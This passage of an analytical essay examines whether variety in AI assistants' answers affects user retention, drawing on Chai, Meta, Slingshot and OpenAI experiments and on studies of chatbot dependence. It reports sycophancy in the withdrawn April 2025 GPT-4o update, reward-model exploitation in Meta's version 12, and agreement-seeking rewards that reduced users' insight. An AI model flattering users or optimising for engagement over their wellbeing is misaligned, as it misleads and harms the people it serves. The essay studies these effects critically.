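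The paper also gives the group size as 5,000 in one place and at least 10,000 in another, and it labels some results day 20 in the text but day 30 in a caption. It reports no confidence intervals. If 10% of new users were still active on day 20, the difference between two groups of 5,000 would have a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, so only a fairly large gain could be distinguished from chance.

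Lu and colleagues attribute the gain to more "captivating and diverse responses", but they did not report any measure of diversity. Mixing the models also changed the quality of the responses. A weak model that reads a stronger model's replies earlier in the conversation will tend to imitate them, and the researchers suggest that the models pick up abilities from one another in this way. One model may also be better at starting a conversation and another at keeping a story going, in which case the mixture would do better than any single model even if users did not care about variety.

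The result rules out the simplest explanation based on quality, that Blended only averaged the quality of its three models. An average would have fallen between the best and the worst of them, but Blended beat all three. To separate the explanations, Chai could have mixed three versions of one model that users rated equally good but that wrote differently, or kept one model and penalised it for repeating itself.

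Chai had an interest in the outcome because it owns the platform, supplied one of the three models and employed some of the researchers. The result also favoured a system that needed about a twentieth as much computation as GPT-3.5.

### Live tests since 2024

No later published test appears to have changed only the variety of an assistant's answers and counted return visits. Two companies have tested other changes to chatbots on real users, and their results give indirect evidence about how variety affects retention.

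Nie and colleagues compared successive versions of Meta's AI characters in seven-day A/B tests. One of their two main measures, engagement breadth, is the average share of periods in the test week in which a person used the characters, which is fairly close to daily active use. Seven of eight versions released after the launch increased engagement breadth, the best by 8.8%.

Version 12, the one that failed, raised breadth by 0.05% but cut engagement among active users by 2.9%. Before the test, the reward model trained on user conversations had scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for the successful versions. A second reward model, trained on conversations with Meta's own testers, had scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had pushed the assistant into replies that the reward model could not score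 reliably, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

Version 12 also used far more emoji, which Meta considered formulaic. But emoji use had already risen sharply in version 11, which increased engagement among active users by 18.2%. The one clear attempt to reduce repetition was a clean-up of stock phrases in the training data. "OMG" alone had appeared in about 4% of replies. The clean-up cut repetitive phrases by 60%, but Meta did not report a separate test of whether it brought people back.

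The other test found that a new version of Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot, significantly improved user retention. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* describes how the team changed the signals that training rewarded. These were predictions of 26 kinds of user behaviour, such as gaining an insight or expressing thanks, and did not include variety.

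Slingshot first tried different combinations of these signals in simulated conversations, in which one model played the user and another predicted whether that user would return. Rewarding only the user's agreement achieved 95% of the full combination's predicted retention gain. It also made simulated users write shorter messages and reveal less about their distress.

One training method produced replies that collapsed into a repeated filler word, yet its predicted retention was still high. A company that relied on such predictions would miss even an extreme loss of variety, so tolerance for repetition has to be tested on people. When the prediction model and live tests both showed a significant change, they had agreed on its direction in 86% of cases, but those tests presumably did not include a chatbot that repeated one word.

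### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update reached everyone on 25 April. The company changed the model's instructions two days later to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

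Training had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. In small A/B tests, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

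Return visits also looked favourable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which relays New York Times reporting. Daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success at OpenAI. A version of the update internally called "HH" won the A/B tests because people came back more often, but the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. Short-run retention is usually a better guide than clicks or ratings, but here it seems to have given the same result.

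The episode concerns flattery, and OpenAI did not report that the update made answers less varied. How flattering an assistant's answers are doesn't determine how varied they are. The episode also doesn't show retention rising at first and falling later, because OpenAI withdrew the model within days over its behavior, too soon to learn whether users would have kept coming back.

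## Whether the recommender results carry over to AI assistants

Anyone who reads the platform experiments as a warning about AI assistants has to accept five premises:

1. Varied recommendations raise long-run retention.
2. They do so through mechanisms that also act on people who use assistants.
3. Preference ratings err as clicks do, by favouring narrow output that does worse later.
4. The variety that platforms tested is the kind that assistants have lost.
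5. Higher retention means that users are better off.

The first, second and fourth would together mean that a more varied assistant keeps more users. The third would explain why developers have not already learned this from their ratings. The fifth matters to anyone who wants assistants to help people as well as keep them as users.

### How far the retention result travels

Varied recommendations seem to raise retention, but only slightly. Variety may account for only part of YouTube's 0.05% gain in daily users. But YouTube had already diversified the comparison page, and a page with no diversification might have done worse. An assistant that gives nearly the same answer every time may be closer to that undiversified page, and if so, it has more to gain than YouTube did.

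Few developers could detect a gain as small as YouTube's. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* reports a three-week live test of Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot with about 6,700 users in each group. If a fifth of users return on day seven, a test of that size can reliably detect only changes of about two percentage points or more. A 0.05% gain would raise that return rate by 0.01 percentage points.

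The specialists at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe also warned against carrying results from one kind of change to another. They agreed that a short-run measure that predicts retention in notification experiments can mislead in ranking experiments. The same caution applies to chatbots, which differ from feeds more than notifications differ from ranking.

Some observational evidence does come from a chatbot. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed about 140,000 sessions from 7,955 users of a website that gave access to OpenAI's models. They measured how much the wording of each person's first few requests varied, excluding the task itself. Each 0.1 increase in the average distance between these requests (identical wordings have a distance of 0) was associated with 58% to 77% more days of later use.

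This evidence has the same weakness as Spotify's churn figures. Someone who arrives with many uses for a chatbot will probably phrase requests in more ways and stay longer, whatever the chatbot replies. The researchers also identified users by IP address, so an office sharing one connection would look like a single user with varied phrasing and a long history. They say their data cannot settle causal claims. They also measured variety in what people typed, which reveals little about variety in the answers.

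### Covering uncertain wants with one answer

When it is uncertain what a user wants, a feed can show several things at once. An assistant that gives a single answer does best to choose the one most likely to please. The film viewer from the earlier example wants a comedy with probability 70% and a thriller with probability 30%, and she likes half of the films of whichever kind she wants. The table shows how she would fare with an assistant.

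| What the assistant does | Chance that she gets a film she likes |
|---|---|
| Always suggests one comedy | 35% |
| Suggests a comedy 70% of the time, a thriller 30% | 29% |
| Suggests a comedy, then the same one when she asks again | 35% |
| Suggests a comedy, then a different comedy | 52.5% |
| Asks which kind she wants, then suggests one film | 50% |
| Suggests two comedies and a thriller in one reply | 67.5% |
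| Asks which kind she wants, then suggests three films | 87.5% |

Making single answers more random lowers this viewer's chances on a first request from 35% to 29%, so a developer who restored variety only in this way would leave her slightly worse off. Variety helps her when she asks again, because a repeated answer wastes the second attempt.

People can also tell an assistant what they want, and a user who types "a comedy, please" has removed the uncertainty that made variety useful. This is probably the best reason to doubt that coverage matters much for assistants, though it applies less to people who haven't yet worked out what they want. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) reports a randomised user study of a model trained to help people work this out during creative writing. Among its users, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 72% for the ordinary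 model with special instructions. All three percentages would fit groups of 25, in which case 84% and 80% differ by one person. However, the trained model earned high ratings earlier in the conversation, and people who used the ordinary model complained that it repeated things.

Options and questions make more work for the user. *RecalibrateGPT* (2026) surveyed 12 heavy users of chatbots. One kept asking follow-up questions because they "couldn't tell what to pick". Another kept retyping the same constraints because the answers drifted, which is a complaint about too much variation. Twelve people are too few to show how common either complaint is.

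### Satiation, learning and the catalogue

People tire of things they see repeatedly and close together. Someone scrolling a feed may see dozens of videos in a visit, while someone who asks an assistant to fix a spreadsheet formula and then to draft an email gets two unrelated replies. But an assistant can use the same phrases in every reply, so people could tire of its style even when their requests have nothing in common.

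Users could also be fond of an assistant's style. Fortune (2026) reported that users protested when OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o, partly because they found the newer model's personality cold. OpenAI said that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, which Fortune put at about 100,000 people. According to *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), people who had grown used to a particular kind of attention from an AI companion could suffer when its behaviour changed.

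An assistant's manner and content can vary separately, though, so a developer could vary the content and keep the manner the same. Varying both at once might drive away the people most attached to the product. Chai's mixture of three chatbots varied both and still kept more users, but they were all new, so none were attached to an earlier manner.

A varied feed also gives the recommender more information about each person. An assistant needs variety less for this purpose, since people tell it what they want, but its developer may need variety more. In simulated conversations, Slingshot generated several candidate replies at each turn and kept the one with the best predicted effect on the user. The predicted gain in retention was 1.00 percentage point with two candidates and 3.74 with 64. Choosing among 64 nearly identical replies would achieve very little, so a model whose replies have become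 less varied gives its developer less to select from. This is a reason to preserve variety in training, though users can still get the single best candidate every time.

The remaining mechanism, a wider catalogue, mostly has no counterpart in AI assistants. YouTube's viewers gain when an unknown creator finds an audience and makes more videos, but no creator depends on an assistant in that way. An assistant's catalogue could be seen as everything it might write, part of which tuning has hidden. Google's researchers counted fewer satisfied visitors after hiding some videos from some users, but those users had no way to reach the hidden videos, while an assistant's user can often get an unusual answer by asking for one.

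For a general assistant, that leaves coverage and satiation, and both depend on how people use it. Coverage matters only if a reply offers several options or the person tries again, and satiation matters only if someone often makes similar requests.

### What raters and clickers each notice

People click based on a title or picture before seeing the content, which is why clickbait works. Raters usually read both answers in full before choosing, so they should be harder to fool in this way.

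Clicks capture the effects of repetition better than paid raters' comparisons do. Someone using a feed has seen yesterday's page, so if she is tired of cake, she clicks on it less, and some of her boredom shows up in the data. A paid rater who compares two answers to a stranger's request hasn't seen the answers that person got before. Suppose one person asks for a metaphor about time on five occasions, and a different rater judges the answers each time. All five raters may prefer the answer that compares time to a river, and each may be right about the answer in front of them, but none of them sees that the person is getting the same metaphor repeatedly.

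Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from users who do have a history. But a thumbs-down on the fifth river teaches the model only that the answer was bad. The model can't learn that the first river was fine unless the training data includes the earlier conversations.

Ratings can favour answers that serve people badly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received advice from a flattering model trusted it more, rated its answers higher and said they were more likely to return. They were also less willing to repair a conflict with another person, by 28% in a study with hypothetical chats and by 10% in one with live chats. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that real conversations that might weaken users' control over their own beliefs and choices received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. Both findings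 concern flattery and influence, so neither shows that raters prefer answers that become tiresome.

Other immediate signals predict retention rather well. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) reports that Chai trained reward models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation and whether the user would retry, meaning ask for another version of the reply. Compared with using no reward model, retention at day 30 was 12.1% higher with the continuation signal, 24.7% higher with the retry signal and 30.3% higher with both. A retry is a request for something different, so it may be the most direct sign in a chatbot's logs that users want more variety, though people also retry when an answer is bad.

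Training directly on return visits doesn't solve the problem, because a single reply has very little influence on whether someone comes back. At Slingshot, candidate replies differed little in predicted return. The chosen candidate's typical advantage was 0.010, compared with 0.140 when the team scored 26 behaviours together.

The claim about clicks is weakly supported, because only Pinterest describes the reversal it predicts. If short tests of feeds usually give the right answer about variety, the analogy gives no reason to expect short tests of assistants to mislead. It is a reason to run them, since a live test of a few weeks includes the repeat visits that a rating of one answer misses.

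### Sameness across users

The platforms varied the items on one person's page. Researchers who study assistants mostly compare repeated answers to the same request, which can represent one person asking many times or many people asking once. The platforms' results are some guide to the first case, because a person who asks every week gets something like a page of recommendations spread over time, but they provide almost no evidence about the second.

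In Spotify's podcast test, personalisation narrowed each person's listening but made listeners less alike. A tuned assistant may narrow what each person gets while giving everyone the same thing. The problem may be growing. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) compared models released from 2023 onwards on two sets of creative prompts and found that their answers had become more similar over time.

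Suppose 40 people apply for a job and ask an assistant for the opening line of their cover letter, and 36 of them get the same line. The employer sees the repetition, but each applicant sees only one good sentence and may never learn that the repetition was why they didn't get an interview. A company that tested a more varied assistant on a random 1% of users would probably find no change in retention, even if the repetition did harm. To measure the harm, it would have to vary the assistant for whole schools or job markets at a time, much as Google's researchers divided up videos as well as viewers.

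People do come across other users' answers in colleagues' emails and on social media, and may learn to recognise the style and dislike it. They might then stop using an assistant for writing. An ordinary A/B test would miss this as well, because both groups read the same emails.

Retention also depends on whether users have a better alternative. If every assistant gives similar responses, bored users have little reason to switch, so retention can be high even when many users are bored.

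### Whether people who return are better off

People generally come back to things that help them. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) makes this case and says the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful, with less weight on time spent. Slingshot's researchers add that nobody can benefit from a mental-health chatbot without returning to it. They also cite an association between heavier use of their product and greater improvement on a standard depression questionnaire. People who feel the chatbot is helping may use it more, so the association doesn't show that extra use causes the improvement.

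OpenAI's experience is a counterexample. The flattering version of GPT-4o that it withdrew had done well on return visits. Staff thought that version was too eager to keep conversations going, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Slingshot's simulations gave a similar result. Rewarding only the user's agreement raised predicted retention by 1.47 percentage points and reduced signs of insight, while rewarding only signs of therapeutic progress raised predicted retention by 0.58 points and increased insight.

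Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest randomised study of these effects in general chatbot use, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to free conversation, set personal topics or set impersonal ones. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less, even after adjusting for their scores at the start. However, the researchers did not randomly assign how long people used ChatGPT, so this result does not establish that longer use caused these changes.

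The researchers did not randomise how long people talked. Someone whose month went badly might see friends less and talk to ChatGPT more. Average use was 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the required five, so the pattern depends heavily on a minority who chose to do much more. MIT Media Lab, which ran the research with OpenAI, describes the links with heavy use as correlations, not causal effects. Loneliness fell slightly on average, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain the drop.

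The randomised part of the study offers one hint about products that hold people's attention. People using the expressive voice talked for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for text, and were less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. Because the voice itself lengthened the conversations, adjusting for time removes any harm that came from the extra minutes.

Newer studies mostly add to the worry but don't settle causation. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that a month of routine conversation with a general assistant shifted people's preferences for emotional support away from humans and towards AI, though nobody had prompted them to seek support. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. In the chat logs studied in *Characterizing Delusional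 Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Those logs came from people who had got into trouble with chatbots, so they are not evidence of what long conversations usually contain.

A smaller trial randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days, and found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The trial's own report, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), found that 40 of 65 people in the word-game group carried on after the study ended, compared with 14 of 65 in the chatbot group. People assigned a companion are probably less attached to it than people who seek one out.

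Variety could make this worse for the heaviest users. Boredom limits how long most people will talk to a chatbot. If a company made its chatbot less repetitive, lonely people might stay longer, and retention would rise whether or not those users were better off. This is speculation, but a developer could check it by measuring loneliness and contact with other people in the same test that measures return visits.

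### Ten gift ideas

How much of this matters depends on the request. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, which summarises a study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist, classifies 28.3% of ChatGPT conversations as guidance, 28.1% as writing and 21.3% as seeking information. These categories are too broad to show where variety helps, since correcting a cover letter and inventing a fairy tale both count as writing.

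A request for ten gift ideas is the closest an assistant comes to a feed, because the reply is a list of suggestions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the person wants something practical, a 30% chance that they want something funny and a 20% chance that they want something sentimental, and each idea of the right kind has a 30% chance of appealing to them. Ten practical ideas would include at least one that appeals 49% of the time. The best mix, with five practical, three funny and two sentimental ideas, would raise that to 72%. If the assistant first asked which kind the person wanted, ten ideas of that kind would include one that appeals 97% of the time.

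People would notice a lack of variety across users when they ask an assistant for gift ideas. If four relatives ask for presents for the same child, and each picks at random from the same list of ten, there is a 50% chance that at least two of them buy the same thing. If they pick from 100 equally good ideas, the chance is 6%. An assistant that gave everyone the same excellent, varied list would do well in a test of a single reply but still lead to duplicate presents.

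### A weekly bedtime story

Satiation is most likely for a parent who asks for a new story every week. To estimate its size with the earlier formula, suppose the assistant tells the same kind of story each week, with an appeal of 10 when fresh and the same sensitivity to repetition as in the earlier example. If 90% of satiation lasts from one day to the next, 48% remains after a week. The appeal falls to 8.1 for the second story, 7.2 for the third and 6.7 for the fourth, and eventually settles at 6.3. A less polished assistant whose stories have an appeal of only 7 but are different every week would have the more appealing story from the fourth week on. If satiation halves each day, almost none is left after a week, and the repeated kind of story keeps nearly all its appeal.

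A rater who reads one story would choose the first assistant in either case. Similarly, researchers found that a judge preferred tuned models' stories when it rated them one at a time, even though the stories resembled one another. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* cites similar results on standard creativity tests, where models score at least as well as people but produce a narrower range of ideas.

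Many children ask for the same story again, and the parent would be the one to stop using the assistant, so a retention test might show no effect for months. Repetition is also easy to fix without retraining, because an assistant can avoid repeating last week's story if it remembers the story or the parent pastes in the title.

### A question about a medicine dose

Variety is almost no help to a parent who asks how much of a medicine to give a child. Suppose, as a made-up rule, that the right dose is 10 mg per kilogram. A 12 kg child then needs 120 mg and a 20 kg child needs 200 mg. The dose should depend on the child, but a parent who asks again about the same child should get the same dose, and only the wording may vary.

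Offering several doses would do more harm than good. A reply that listed 120, 160 and 200 mg would be more likely to include the right dose than a single guess, but the parent couldn't tell which it was. Offering a range helps only when people can recognise a good option, as they can with films and presents. When the assistant is unsure of the dose, it is more useful to ask the child's weight and refer the parent to the label or a pharmacist.

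Return visits are also a poor measure of whether an assistant's answer helped. A parent who gets a clear, correct answer may not ask about medicines again for months, while one who gets a vague answer may come back three times that evening, much as people searched more when Bing deliberately showed them worse results.
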